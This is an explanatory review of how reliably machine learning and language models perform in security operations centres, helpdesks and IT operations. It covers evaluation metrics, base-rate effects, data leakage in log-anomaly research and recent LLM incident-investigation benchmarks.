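# Machine learning and language models in security operations and IT support: the record on reliability

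## What security centres, helpdesks and IT operations teams do, and how reliability is measured

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's computer systems for attacks and investigates warnings. A helpdesk takes requests from end users, who use devices or accounts but aren't responsible for maintaining or defending them. An IT operations team keeps shared systems such as websites and databases running and repairs them when they fail. Machine learning software, which derives its rules from past examples, has been used in this work for about two decades, and large language models since around 2023. The reliability of such software depends on which step of the work it takes over, what counts as an error, and who receives the output. An end user cannot easily check a technical answer that a trained analyst would question.

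### An alert

Sign-ins and software updates each leave a line in a log. In *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, guidance from the US standards agency NIST, Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025) call any such observable occurrence an event. They reserve "incident" for an occurrence that endangers information or a system without lawful authority, or that breaks the law or security policy. An alert is a warning that a detection rule or a model has matched recorded activity, which may or may not be an incident. A SIEM (security information and event management system) collects logs and alerts so that analysts can search them.

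Hastings and Moore (2025), in *Authentication-Event Processing for Enhanced SOC Investigations*, worked through two high-severity alerts from a university's SOC. One concerned a sign-in attempt from an unfamiliar location. They compared the attempt with the user's sign-ins just before and after it, and found that it came from Australia while the user was based in the central United States. The user's longer history contained no successful sign-in from Australia, so they judged the alert a true positive, meaning a correct warning.

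They judged the other alert a false positive. It reported a password spray, in which an attacker tries one password against many accounts so that no single account locks. A spray would mostly produce wrong-password errors, but the sign-in behind this alert had failed because of a configuration error. The success rate of sign-ins across all users had also not dipped at the time.

Neither verdict could come from the alert alone. The first is also uncertain, because a user who had just landed in Sydney on holiday would leave much the same trace, and it might take a phone call to tell the two apart.

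In a typical SOC, junior "tier-1" analysts make this first decision, called triage: they close the alert or escalate it to a more expert colleague. Kersten, Beelen and colleagues (2025), in *A Field Study to Uncover and a Tool to Support the Alert Investigation Process*, list four kinds of information that bear on it:

- whether the alert is relevant to this organisation at all
- related alerts
- the behaviour of the internal machine involved
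- evidence of the attack itself, including any sign that it succeeded

In a study of one commercial SOC, tier-1 analysts escalated signs of successful attacks. They dismissed false positives, harmless scans, minor policy violations and failed attacks on internet-facing machines.

So a dismissed alert is not necessarily a false one. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues separate true attacks, which compromise a system or cause damage, from attempts that fail. They also separate false positives, where the detector mistakes harmless activity for an attack, from benign triggers, where the rule matches correctly but the activity has a legitimate business reason. These distinctions affect scores. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) built a test that labels an alert as attack-related if it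 matches any annotated step of an attack, including early probing of a web server. An analyst could correctly close some of those alerts under the commercial centre's rules and still be marked as having missed them.

### A helpdesk ticket

The University of Central Florida's incident policy (UCF IT, 2016) describes how its IT department handles support requests. Suppose an employee cannot open her email and needs it to do her job. She phones, and a support agent opens a ticket, the record of her request from report to closure. The ticket gets "high" priority and a target of one business day because the fault stops her work and she has no workaround. The target is one hour for a fault that halts a class in progress and three business days for one that only slows somebody down. If the agent solves the problem during the call, the ticket counts as a first-call resolution. Otherwise it goes to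 a specialist group.

Finding that group can be hard. *TaDaa* (2022), which presents a system for suggesting ticket assignments, describes organisations with hundreds or thousands of possible teams. It also identifies bottlenecks when a group leader picks a person and when that person looks for past solutions. A wrong choice sends the ticket back to the queue. Software companies often arrange support in levels as well. At IBM, according to *What do Support Analysts Know about Their Customers?* (2019), L0 verifies ownership, L1 helps with basic user errors, L2 gives expert help with using the product, and developers at L3 deal with bugs.

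The end of the ticket matters most for measurement. When the technician believes the email works again, the ticket moves to "awaiting user confirmation" and the clock for the time target stops. The technician must then contact the employee, and may mark the ticket resolved after three attempts without an answer. The system closes it three days later unless she reopens it. "Resolved" therefore means either that the employee confirmed the fix or that she never replied, and anyone who trains or tests software on old tickets can't tell which from that label alone.

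### An outage

Google's *Effective Troubleshooting*, a chapter on how its engineers handle failures, describes a case from App Engine, the company's service for hosting other people's applications. A customer reported that an application had become slow. Response times had risen nearly tenfold and processor use had almost quadrupled. The engineers ruled out the usual explanations because traffic had not grown apart from one brief spike, the slowdown had begun on a Saturday, when nobody was changing anything, and other applications on the same infrastructure were running normally.

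A developer then noticed that one type of database request had increased along with the delays, which suggested a missing index. The engineers ruled this out when they followed individual requests through the system and found that images, which did not come from that database, were slow too. The customer had a public launch the following week, so the engineers set aside the search for the cause and recommended more powerful machines, which reduced the delays to an acceptable level.

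The root cause, found later, was a bug in the application's access control that created a new permission record whenever anyone visited one particular address. An automated security scanner had created thousands of these records in half an hour, and the application then checked all of them on every request. Fixing the bug and deleting the records restored normal speed.

Engineers in such cases rely mainly on metrics (measurements over time), logs and traces (records of a request's path from one service to the next). *TrioXpert* (2025) uses the same data to automate parts of the job. *CloudIR-Bench* (2026), a test built on cloud incidents, divides the work into detection, triage, diagnosis and mitigation. Triage here means judging severity and choosing a team, and diagnosis includes root cause analysis, the search for the fault that set off the symptoms. The order varies in practice. Google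 tells its engineers to get the service working as well as possible before they look for the cause, while preserving the logs they will need later.

### Where software can enter

Software can do five jobs in these chains. It can sort, by ranking alerts or proposing a team for the email ticket. It can gather evidence, such as a user's sign-in history, and explain it in writing. It can decide, by closing an alert or naming a root cause, and act, by locking an account or moving an application to larger machines.

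Nelson and colleagues advise organisations to rely on software to reduce the volume of events to what people can view, so sorting is hard to avoid. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) groups research on the security side by stage: filtering alerts before they reach an analyst, ranking the rest, linking alerts that belong to the same attack, and language-model assistance throughout.

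Mistakes do more harm towards the end of the chain. A badly routed ticket comes back, which causes some delay. A wrong explanation reaches a person who may catch it, although people tend to check automated answers less carefully (automation bias). If software closes an alert wrongly or runs a harmful command, perhaps nobody checks until the damage appears.

A large language model (LLM) is trained on text and produces text in reply to a prompt. Given only the wording of the password-spray alert, it could describe that type of attack, but it would lack the sign-in logs that settled the case. With retrieval-augmented generation, software first fetches relevant documents, such as the centre's own procedures, and the model answers from them. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (Habibzadeh, Fevzi and Ebrahimi Atani, 2025) presents this as a way to help reduce plausible but false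 statements and fill gaps in specialist knowledge. An agent is a language model that can call tools in several steps. For example, it could look up the failed sign-in, find the configuration error, and then query the success rate for all users. An LLM judge is a language model that grades another model's answers. Researchers use judges because a root cause written in free text has no single correct wording, but the scores are reliable only to the extent that the judge agrees with competent people.

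### Counting errors

Suppose a detector flags some cases and passes over the others, and somebody knows the truth about each one. Four measures then describe its errors, here for attacks, though they work the same way for faults:

- Recall = attacks flagged ÷ all attacks.
- False-negative rate = attacks missed ÷ all attacks, which equals 1 − recall.
- Precision = attacks flagged ÷ everything flagged.
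- F1 score = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), the harmonic mean of the two.

Precision depends heavily on the base rate, the share of real attacks among all cases. If 1% of 10,000 alerts are attacks, a detector with 95% recall catches 95 of the 100 attacks. If it also flags 5% of the 9,900 harmless alerts, it raises 495 false alarms. Only 95 of the 590 flagged alerts are then real attacks, so precision is about 16% and the F1 score is about 0.28.

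If half the alerts were attacks, the same detector would have a precision of 95%. A test set with equal numbers of attacks and harmless events can make a detector look far better than it would be in real use. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, also misleads. The detector in the example is right 95% of the time, but a program that closed every alert without reading it would be right 99% of the time.

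One per cent may be too high. At the research computing centre that Yang and colleagues studied, about 0.01% of alerts were linked to a true attack. At that rate, the same detector would raise roughly 500 false alarms for each real attack, whether or not it caught the attack. Axelsson (2000) described the same problem in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, using a hypothetical small site with a million log records a day, 20 of them from intrusions. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would have to wrongly flag no more than one harmless record in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms would be real, and Axelsson expected that the person on duty would by then have stopped caring about them.

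### What an error costs

The F1 score counts a missed attack and a false alarm equally. Out of 100 attacks, one detector might catch 90 and raise 50 false alarms, while another catches 60 and raises none. Both would have an F1 score of 0.75, though the second misses four times as many attacks.

The two errors in triage are rarely equally serious. Tsegai and colleagues point out that a closed alert may get no further review, so a dismissed attack can continue undetected. Needless escalation wastes an expert's time, which can also lead to missed attacks. *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Security Operations* (2026) treats triage as a choice of which alerts to escalate when analysts have limited capacity, because unnecessary escalations can delay more serious investigations. In the worked example, if analysts had time for only 200 of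 the 590 flagged alerts and picked them at random, they would reach about 32 of the 95 real attacks the detector had found. Recall would fall from 95% to about 32% in practice.

If a helpdesk technician closes the email ticket too early, the employee will probably notice and complain. A SOC lacks this protection when it misses an attack that nobody else has noticed.

### Speed, satisfaction and correctness

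Many organisations measure speed, workload or user satisfaction rather than correctness. SOCs often measure workload by the time an analyst takes to clear a ticket, according to Hastings and Moore. Helpdesks track mean time to resolution, the average time between opening an incident and closing it. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) describes how cloud providers such as Microsoft try to minimise the time to mitigate. *Incident Management*, a University of Texas service page from Enterprise Technology, lists user satisfaction and quick restoration of service as separate targets.

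One of these measures can improve while another gets worse. An analyst who mistakenly closes an alert about a real attack in ten seconds improves the average handling time. The App Engine customer had acceptable service in time for the launch while the cause was still unknown, which was a sensible outcome but would score poorly on a test of diagnosis. A user may be pleased with a clear, friendly answer that is wrong. A finding that a tool saves time or pleases its users therefore does not show whether it gets more cases right.

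### Kinds of evidence

Correctness is also the hardest of these to measure in a working SOC, because there is no record of the attacks that went undetected. Kersten and colleagues addressed this by replaying the network traffic of ten attacks into a live centre's sensors. Of the 200 alerts they gave to analysts, 22 came from the replayed attacks. Most research takes place in settings further from daily work. Ndichu and colleagues grade studies by setting, ranking evidence from live operations above public benchmarks and simulations, and small or synthetic data sets lowest. They add that the grade does not reflect a study's scientific merit.

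| Kind of evidence | What researchers do | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded data | Run a method on old logs, alerts or tickets with known labels | Precision and recall on those cases | Whether the labels are right; how staff would use the output |
| Benchmark | Give several systems the same tasks and scoring rules | Which system does better on those tasks | Performance at another site, with its own base rate and habits |
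| Controlled experiment | Assign people at random to work with or without a tool | Whether the tool changes accuracy or speed | Whether the effect lasts in daily work |
| Field observation | Watch or log a system in real use | Workload, speed and actual patterns of use | Errors that nobody discovered; often, what caused a change |
| Interview | Ask staff about their work | What they trust or avoid, and their reasons | How often the tool is wrong |
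| Incident report | Reconstruct a particular failure | That such a failure can happen, and how | How common it is |

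## Machine learning before language models: results on recorded data and in production

Most of the early evidence comes from tests on recorded data. Machine learning did well in these tests at all five jobs below, and it also reached production for most of those jobs. Scores fell when researchers repeated some of the tests under conditions closer to real use.

### Detecting intrusions

Dorothy Denning set out the basic method in *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987). A program keeps a statistical profile of each user, such as the average number of failed sign-ins per day and how much that number varies. It raises an alarm when a new count is more than *d* standard deviations from the average. For any distribution, at most 1/*d*² of values can be that far out, so with *d* = 4 no more than 6.25% of ordinary days would cause an alarm. The method needs no examples of attacks, so it might catch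 new kinds. But it assumes that attacks look unusual, and its alarms are useful only if unusual behaviour is often an attack.

In 1998 and 1999, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory recorded simulated network traffic with planted attacks, and part of it became a table of labelled connections for the KDD Cup, a 1999 competition. Researchers trained classifiers on that table for more than a decade and often reported accuracy above 90%. *A Detailed Analysis of the KDD CUP 99 Data Set* (Tavallaee et al., 2009) found that about 78% of the training records and 75% of the test records were duplicates. Mahoney and Chan (2003) had already found another flaw in the 1999 recordings. Every packet carries a counter that limits how far it can travel. The values 126 and 253 appeared only in attack traffic, while most ordinary packets had 127 or 254. A program could therefore score well by learning this side effect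 of the simulation.

### Grouping and grading alerts

Other researchers left the detectors alone and worked on the alerts they produce. DeepCASE, which van Ede and colleagues published in 2022, groups alerts by what came before them. Suppose the detectors on a laptop report a suspicious download, then an unfamiliar program, then a connection to an unknown server. DeepCASE proceeds as follows:

1. It takes the latest event and a short run of earlier events on the same machine.
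2. A neural network tries to predict the latest event from the earlier ones, and gives each earlier event a weight for how much it helped.
3. The software groups sequences that end in the same event and have similar weights, so that irrelevant events in between make little difference.
4. An analyst examines a few sequences from each group and assigns a risk level, which later sequences in the group inherit. Anything that fits no group goes to the analyst.

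On data from real organisations, DeepCASE reduced analysts' workload by 90.53% and underestimated the risk in fewer than 0.001% of cases. The second figure is a share of all cases, most of which are harmless. At a site where 0.01% of alerts belong to true attacks, as at the centre Yang and colleagues studied, errors in 0.001% of cases could amount to a tenth of the attacks. Ndichu and colleagues add that DeepCASE has little data to work with at a new site, and that an attacker could in theory disrupt its groups by injecting events.

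Microsoft's Copilot Guided Response, launched in April 2024, is an unusually well-documented production system. *AI-Driven Guided Response for Security Operation Centers with Microsoft Copilot for Security* (Freitas and Gharib, 2024) describes how it works. The part that grades incidents is a random forest, a vote among a few hundred decision trees, not a language model as the product's name suggests. For each alert, the software records the organisation, the detector, the severity and 67 numerical features. It adds up the alerts in each incident and compresses the result to about 40 numbers. The forest then predicts one of three grades: true positive, false positive or benign positive, meaning activity that is merely informational. Microsoft retrains the forest every week on grades that customers' analysts gave to past incidents.

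On held-out incidents from 12 regions, precision averaged 0.87 and recall 0.86 across the three grades. The live system shows a grade only above a confidence threshold at which about 90% of grades are correct, so it covers 41% of incidents. Freitas and Gharib's summary reports this coverage as "41% recall", but the figure is not the share of attacks the system catches.

In one region, analysts had graded 1,149 of the 9,160 test incidents as real attacks. The model graded 170 of these as benign and 50 as false, so it missed 19% of the real attacks. Freitas and Gharib describe this error as rare, at 2.4%, because they divide the 220 mistakes by all 9,160 incidents. Some of these mistakes would not reach customers, because the live system withholds its less confident grades. Many may also come from differing definitions, since four-fifths of all the model's errors in that region involved the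 benign grade, which security centres define inconsistently.

Guided Response also recommends one of three actions: containing an account, isolating a device or stopping a virtual machine. The average F1 score for these recommendations was 0.99, but the test covered only alerts on which an analyst had taken one of those actions. In the largest region, 86% of those actions were account containments, so always recommending containment would have been right 86% of the time there. The test doesn't show whether the model can tell when to act at all. The paper calls full automation largely impractical, because it would need confidence of around 99% to avoid disabling something important by mistake.

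Customers responded positively to 89% of recommendations, which Microsoft measured by whether customers confirmed or dismissed each one. This is evidence of acceptance, but it may overstate accuracy because an analyst who trusts the tool too much would also confirm its mistakes. A confirmed mistake could then become a training label the following week.

Microsoft released GUIDE, a data set of one million graded incidents from 6,100 organisations, with the paper. GUIDE covers only two weeks, and its training and test sets both contain incidents from the whole period, so a good score is little evidence of how well a model would perform a few months later. Guided Response advises analysts on incidents that existing detectors have found. *GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (2026) describes a generative system Microsoft has since built, which runs continuously and looks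 for threats by itself.

Few other systems have results from working security operations centres. A survey by Ndichu and colleagues lists one that reduced false positives by 53% and another that caught 99.6% of the most critical alerts at a single organisation. Both come from a group led by Tao Ban, who co-wrote the survey.

### Routing tickets

Ticket routing began with software bugs. Anvik, Hiew and Murphy (2006), in *Who Should Fix This Bug?*, trained a classifier on old bug reports and the names of the developers who had resolved them. The classifier treated each report as a list of words and learned how strongly each word pointed to each developer. For a new report, it added up these weights and suggested the developer with the highest total. Its precision was 57% for the Eclipse project and 64% for Firefox. A helpdesk classifier can work the same way, with "mailbox" counting towards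 the email group and "password" towards the accounts group.

Later systems used more data and neural networks. Pham, Jain and colleagues (2020) reported an F1 score of 82.9% for *DeepTriage*, which suggests the team responsible for each incident in Microsoft's Azure cloud and had been in use there since October 2017. TaDaa put the right group among its top three suggestions for 95.2% of tickets, in an organisation with more than 3,000 groups. Including the right group in three suggestions is easier than naming one team, so the two scores aren't comparable.

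Ticket routing suits machine learning because the receiving team soon notices a mistake and sends the ticket back, which also corrects the label. But the right teams for tickets change whenever a company reorganises. A classifier that learned to send email faults to a team that no longer exists will keep doing so until somebody retrains it.

### Predicting disk failures

Hard disks record their own health, including how many damaged sectors they have replaced and how many errors they found when scanning their surface. To predict failures, an engineer collects these readings for every disk each day and labels a day's readings "failing" if the disk broke down within, say, the next two weeks. A classifier learns which readings tend to precede a breakdown. It then ranks the disks in use by their predicted risk of failure, and the operator moves data off those with the highest risk.

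*Failure Trends in a Large Disk Drive Population* (Pinheiro, Weber and Barroso, 2007) examined more than 100,000 disks at Google. After its first scan error, a disk was 39 times as likely to fail within 60 days as a disk without one. Yet more than 56% of the disks that failed had shown none of the four strongest warning signs. No method that used only those four signs could have predicted more than 44% of the failures, however much data it learned from.

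Microsoft improved on this by adding signals from the operating system. *Improving Service Availability of Cloud Systems by Predicting Disk Error* (Xu and colleagues, 2018) describes a model that ranks disks by risk so that Azure can move customers' virtual machines to healthier ones. An unnecessary move does little harm, nobody is trying to deceive the model, and the prediction can eventually be checked if the disk is left alone. Intrusion detection has none of these advantages. The paper also warns against testing such a model on randomly chosen days, because the model is then trained on data from after the days it is tested on. Much of the research on logs had the same problem.

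### Finding anomalies in logs

*DeepLog* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2017) treats a log as a kind of language. A program contains a fixed number of statements that write to the log, so DeepLog reduces each line to its fixed wording. It turns "Took 10 seconds to build instance" into "Took \* seconds to build instance" and stores the 10 separately.

If a normal run produces message types 22, 5, 11, 9, 11 and 26, DeepLog with a window of three learns that 9 can follow 22, 5, 11 and that 11 can follow 5, 11, 9. It uses an LSTM, a neural network that carries information forward through a sequence. After training, the LSTM gives a probability for every possible next message, and DeepLog raises an alarm if the actual next message is not among the most probable few. A second check looks for unusual values, such as a step that took far longer than normal.

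The main test of DeepLog used logs from HDFS, a file system spread over more than 200 machines. DeepLog trained on 4,855 normal sessions, under 1% of the total. It predicted each message from the previous ten and accepted any of the nine most probable types, out of only 29. Its F1 score was 0.96, compared with 0.94 for a simple table of which message usually follows which, so the neural network added little.

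Logs from Blue Gene/L, a supercomputer, were harder because many message types appeared only in certain periods. After training on the first 1% of normal entries, DeepLog caught every anomaly, but only 16% of its alarms were real. That share rose to 82% when Du and colleagues assumed that a user would report each false alarm and the model would learn from it. The improvement depends on someone who can recognise a false alarm. An operator of that supercomputer might be able to, but an office worker who sees a warning about her laptop probably couldn't.

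### Why high scores did not carry over

In *Outside the Closed World*, Sommer and Paxson (2010) asked why so few centres used the anomaly detectors that researchers kept publishing. They argued that machine learning is good at finding things similar to its training examples. A spam filter is trained on both spam and ordinary mail, but an anomaly detector is trained only on normal activity and must treat everything else as suspect. That works if the training data cover all normal behaviour (the "closed world" of the title), but network traffic varies too much for them ever to do so.

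Errors also do more harm than in other uses of machine learning, such as a shop's book recommendations, where a wrong suggestion does almost none. Even a correctly detected anomaly leaves a "semantic gap", because the detector shows only that something is unusual and the analyst needs to know whether it is dangerous. Without dismissing machine learning, Sommer and Paxson advised researchers to aim at narrow, well-defined threats and to find out what their detectors had learned.

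Later results mostly fit their argument. Guided Response classifies kinds of incidents that analysts have graded before and, according to its paper, does not address attacks that existing detectors miss. DeepLog is a partial exception because it learns only from normal activity yet did well on the HDFS logs, where a small set of messages recurs in regular patterns and the closed-world assumption nearly holds.

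*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2022) checked 30 papers from leading security conferences for ten common mistakes and found at least three in every paper. The most common was sampling bias, where the data do not represent real conditions, which affected 90% of the papers at least in part. Data snooping, where the model learns from information it would not have in real use, such as future events, affected 73%. Other mistakes included unreliable labels, clues that exist only in the test data, and testing only in the laboratory.

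They also showed that a detector's results can mislead without a comparison to a simpler method. In recorded traffic from an attack on internet-connected devices, a published detector built from many neural networks found the attack. A simple check for unusual numbers of packets did at least as well, so the test gave no reason to use the neural networks.

### Re-tests of log detectors

Data snooping, also called data leakage, can easily happen by accident. For example, a researcher may cut a log into pieces, shuffle them, and use most for training and the rest for testing. The training data then includes messages from before and after almost every test piece. Le and Zhang (2022), in *Log-based Anomaly Detection with Deep Learning*, tested published detectors on Blue Gene/L this way, then retested them using the first 80% of the log for training and the last 20% for testing. Xiao, Sung and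 colleagues (2026), in *Protocol-Sensitive Evaluation of Log Anomaly Detection*, made a similar comparison with a 70/30 split.

| Detector, tested on Blue Gene/L | Re-test | F1, shuffled | F1, in order of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLog | Le and Zhang | 0.927 | 0.426 |
| LogAnomaly (order and number of messages) | Le and Zhang | 0.931 | 0.483 |
| PLELog (wording of messages) | Le and Zhang | 0.949 | 0.744 |
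| Decision trees on message counts | Xiao and colleagues | 0.989 | 0.396 |
| LSTM on message order | Xiao and colleagues | 0.916 | 0.282 |
| Decision trees on message wording | Xiao and colleagues | 0.955 | 0.492 |

DeepLog's score fell because of false alarms. In the time-ordered test, it still caught 99% of the anomalous periods, but it also flagged more than half of the normal ones because it treats any message type that wasn't in its training data as an anomaly. Detectors trained on labelled examples of both normal and abnormal activity did better. Two of them scored around 0.94 on a different supercomputer's log, but that test contained only eight anomalous periods, so the figure is uncertain. *Log-based Anomaly Detection of Enterprise Software* (2023) also found that ordering a company's own logs by time lowered most scores.

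Drift, a change in the data after training, explains much of the fall. Of the 2,746 message types in the Blue Gene/L log, 1,222 first appeared in the period that Xiao and colleagues used for testing. The effect varied over time, so testing on a single period could make a detector look successful. The researchers also scored detectors on how well they ranked anomalies above normal activity, with 1 as a perfect score. The decision trees on message counts scored 0.90 on the tenth of the log just after the halfway point, but only 0.38 on the next tenth, even with more training data.

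HDFS has a different weakness, which is that its sessions are very repetitive. Xiao and colleagues found that when sessions were split randomly into training and test sets, 99.95% of the test sessions had exactly the same message counts as some training session. When they kept identical sessions in the same set, the F1 score of the decision trees fell from 0.998 to 0.582. The score of logistic regression, the simplest method they tried, fell only from 0.989 to 0.934. The most elaborate method is therefore not always the safest choice, although logistic regression also did badly on Blue Gene/L.

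Moving a detector to another system was harder still. Xiao and colleagues trained a model on HDFS logs and used it to rank periods in the Blue Gene/L log. An operator who checked the top 5% of the ranking would have found about 16% of the anomalies, even though the model had been given the wording of the new system's messages in advance.

These time-ordered results may understate how well detectors work in production, because the researchers did not retrain their detectors, while Microsoft retrains Guided Response every week. But retraining needs recent, correct labels, which in a security centre come from busy analysts.

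### What "99% false positives" meant

In *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) studied what analysts think of their alarms by surveying 20 people who worked in security centres and interviewing 21. The figure in the title comes from the participants' impressions, not from a count of alerts.

When asked further, analysts attributed most of these alarms to benign triggers (correct matches on legitimate activity), so the 99% figure doesn't mean that detectors are wrong 99% of the time. An administrator who runs a scanning tool at night looks much like an intruder doing the same. A more accurate detector would still raise that alarm, and the analyst can dismiss it only by knowing that the administrator had scheduled the scan. Participants wanted alarms to include such context and the reason they had fired.

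This loose use of "false positive" also makes training data inconsistent. If one analyst grades the administrator's scan as a false positive and another grades it as benign, a model trained on both grades will seem to make errors whichever one it predicts.

### Faults that language-model tests could inherit

Language models at least partly avoid one of these problems. They don't need to learn a system's messages from scratch, so a new message won't necessarily look like an anomaly. In the re-test by Xiao and colleagues, the method that used the words in each message did best on the later part of the Blue Gene/L log, which hints at this advantage.

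Language models could make leakage harder to detect. The HDFS and Blue Gene/L logs have been public for well over a decade, along with their labels and many papers that discuss them. A language model may have been trained on this material, and splitting the log by time does not prevent that. Testing on private or newly recorded data is safer.

Clues that exist only in the test data can also remain when the method changes. In the alert test that Tsegai and colleagues built, two rules about web-server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the 1,022 harmless ones. A program that escalated alerts from those two rules and closed everything else would have an F1 score of about 0.99 without investigating anything. The language models were not told about this pattern, so their scores may still reflect real investigation, but a method tuned on the same alerts could exploit it. All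 the alerts came from one simulated attack over four days, and all but five of the attack alerts concerned the early search for weaknesses in a website. A high score on this test would be weak evidence of how well a method handles alerts about stolen passwords or an intruder already inside the network.

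## How well language models investigate security incidents in benchmarks

Grading an alert means choosing from a short list of verdicts, but an investigator also has to work out which account the attacker took over, how the malicious file arrived, and what is still running. Since 2025, researchers have built benchmarks for this work from staged attacks and training exercises, where they know the right answers. Scores have risen quickly. The better models can answer most questions about an incident, but they often miss the parts of an attack that set off no alert.

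### Answering from supplied evidence

The simplest benchmark design gives the model all the evidence at once. *CyberSOCEval* (Deason, Bali and colleagues, 2025), from Meta and the security company CrowdStrike, does this with two sets of multiple-choice questions. The first set has 609 questions about what malicious programs did when run in a sandbox, an isolated computer that records a program's actions. The second has 588 questions about 45 published reports on attackers and their methods.

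A question can have several right options, and a model scores only if it picks all of them and no others, so a partly right answer gets zero. The models scored 23–34% on the malware questions and 43–53% on the report questions. Random guessing would succeed on fewer than 1% of the malware questions and 2% of the report questions. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, had less of an advantage here than in mathematics or coding.

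These results date from the benchmark's launch in 2025, before the researchers could test GPT-5 or Claude 4, so they don't show how well current models perform. The first malware scores were wrong because of a bug in the benchmark's code. A Microsoft team found the bug, and Deason and colleagues corrected the scores in October 2025. The benchmark is also easier than a real investigation in one respect, because its multiple-choice options list the possible findings.

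### Searching the logs

For *ExCyTIn-Bench*, Wu, Velazco and colleagues (2025) staged eight attacks on a fictional company in Microsoft's cloud and collected 57 tables of logs. The model has to find out on its own what the tables contain. It writes a database query, reads the result and decides what to look up next, for up to 25 steps.

To produce questions, the researchers linked each alert to the accounts, addresses and files it mentions, so two alerts that mention the same account are connected through it. They then picked pairs of alerts and had a language model write a question for each pair, with the first alert as background and a detail of the second as the answer. The model being tested must find that detail by following the links. The process produced 7,542 questions, and 589 of them form the test.

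A right answer earns 1 point. A wrong answer can still earn partial credit for each intermediate clue the model reports: 0.4 for the last clue before the answer, 0.16 for the one before that, and so on. The average score therefore overstates the share of questions a model gets right. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in the 2026 version of the paper, averaged 0.606, so it answered at most 61% of the questions correctly.

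GPT-4o judged the answers. Wu and colleagues checked 163 of its gradings by hand and found no errors, which is believable because most answers are a single name or address. But their rules are lenient, since an answer that names two candidates counts as correct if one of them is right. The security experts they consulted thought such an answer was still useful to an analyst. It would be less useful to software that locks accounts, which could lock out an innocent colleague.

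The test also relies heavily on alerts that other software has already raised. In one comparison, GPT-4o scored 0.459 with alerts alone, 0.260 with both alerts and raw logs, and 0.213 with raw logs alone. The raw logs mostly hindered the model because the researchers had built the questions from the alerts, so a good score is mainly evidence that a model can connect existing alerts.

*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) used a wider range of evidence, including recorded network traffic, copies of a computer's memory, malicious files and phishing emails. Its benchmark, SIABench, has 25 incidents with 229 questions, taken from websites where junior analysts train. The model works on a virtual machine with command-line tools and can install more. SIABench also has a separate set of alerts to sort into true and false.

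Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best of the 11 models tested, answering an average of 81.7% of the questions in each incident correctly, just ahead of GPT-5 at 80.7%. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 got every question right in only 8 of the 25 incidents, and GPT-5 in only 5.

### One question from prompt to grade

One SIABench incident concerns a port scan, in which an attacker tries many of a machine's ports (its numbered network entrances) to see which ones respond. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, handled the question as follows:

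1. The prompt tells the model to act as a defensive analyst and to write down its reasoning before each action. It also describes the incident and lists the available tools and the file of recorded traffic.
2. The question is whether there is evidence of port scanning and, if so, which address is responsible.
3. The model notes that a scan usually means connection attempts from one address to various ports. It runs a command that counts connections by source, destination and port.
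4. A second request to the same model condenses the command's output. It reports that 10.251.96.4 made 6,365 connections to 10.251.96.5, mainly on port 80.
5. The model names 10.251.96.4. A Gemini model compares this with the known answer, and it is correct.

The model reached the right answer, but its reasoning was weak. It treated thousands of connections to one port as evidence of a scan, which by definition tries many ports. The grader checks only the final answer, so a lucky guess would have earned the same mark.

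The wording of the questions also affected the models' answers. The training website's original question asked only which address was responsible for the scan. GPT-4o-mini responded by looking at overall traffic between the machines and named 10.251.96.5, which was the target of the scan. In another incident, the original question mentioned a PHP file, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet found the file's web address by searching for ".php". When the researchers removed that hint, the model searched for programs and archives instead and found nothing.

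Even the reworded questions guide the model on what to look for and in what order. When Jajodia and colleagues gave GPT-5 all the questions about an incident at once, its score on network traffic fell from 88% to 75%. They accept guidance in the questions as a limitation because junior analysts also work under guidance. A centre that wants software to investigate alone would need a harder test.

### Finding what the alert leaves out

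If an alert reports that somebody used stolen credentials, a model could repeat this, call it an attack and be right without investigating anything. Begimher, Leo and colleagues (2026) call this "alert parroting" in *SIR-Bench*. A real investigation might find that the intruder moved into other accounts, opened particular storage folders and copied data to an outside address.

A team at Amazon Web Services took 129 patterns from past security cases and replayed them in test cloud accounts. A language model wrote variations, which engineers reviewed, bringing the total to 794 cases, of which 475 were attacks and 319 were harmless. Each pattern has about six cases, so the set amounts to far fewer than 794 independent tests. For each case, engineers listed the findings that a thorough investigation should produce and marked those that required a search beyond the alert.

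Amazon tested only its own agent, which correctly identified 97.1% of the attacks and dismissed 73.4% of the harmless cases. According to the paper's summary, it found 41.9% of the expected new evidence in the attack cases. That figure is inconsistent with the breakdown by type of attack, where the rate is 41.9% for the best of the four types and 18.0% to 35.7% for the others. The average, weighted by number of cases, is about 34%. The breakdown also implies that the agent dismissed about 69% of the harmless cases, not 73.4%.

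On either set of figures, the agent reached the right verdict on almost every attack but found well under half of the new evidence. It could not have found some of what it missed, because its only logs recorded requests to Amazon's cloud services, and those logs don't show what a malicious program does inside a machine.

Here a simple text comparison replaces the LLM judge. A finding counts if it shares enough words, in the same order, with the expected one. This method agreed with human decisions 91.3% of the time, but it can miss a reversal of meaning. For example, "The stolen key never opened the payroll folder" would match "The stolen key opened the payroll folder". False findings also don't lower the score for findings.

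*SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the next stage, cleaning up a machine after a break-in. The researchers, from Alibaba and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, attacked ten cloud machines and copied their disks. The model receives a disk copy and a security product's alerts and scan results. It then writes reports on the intrusion and the machine's weaknesses, along with a repair plan. The researchers designed the attacks so that only 30–40% of the attacker's actions would set off alerts.

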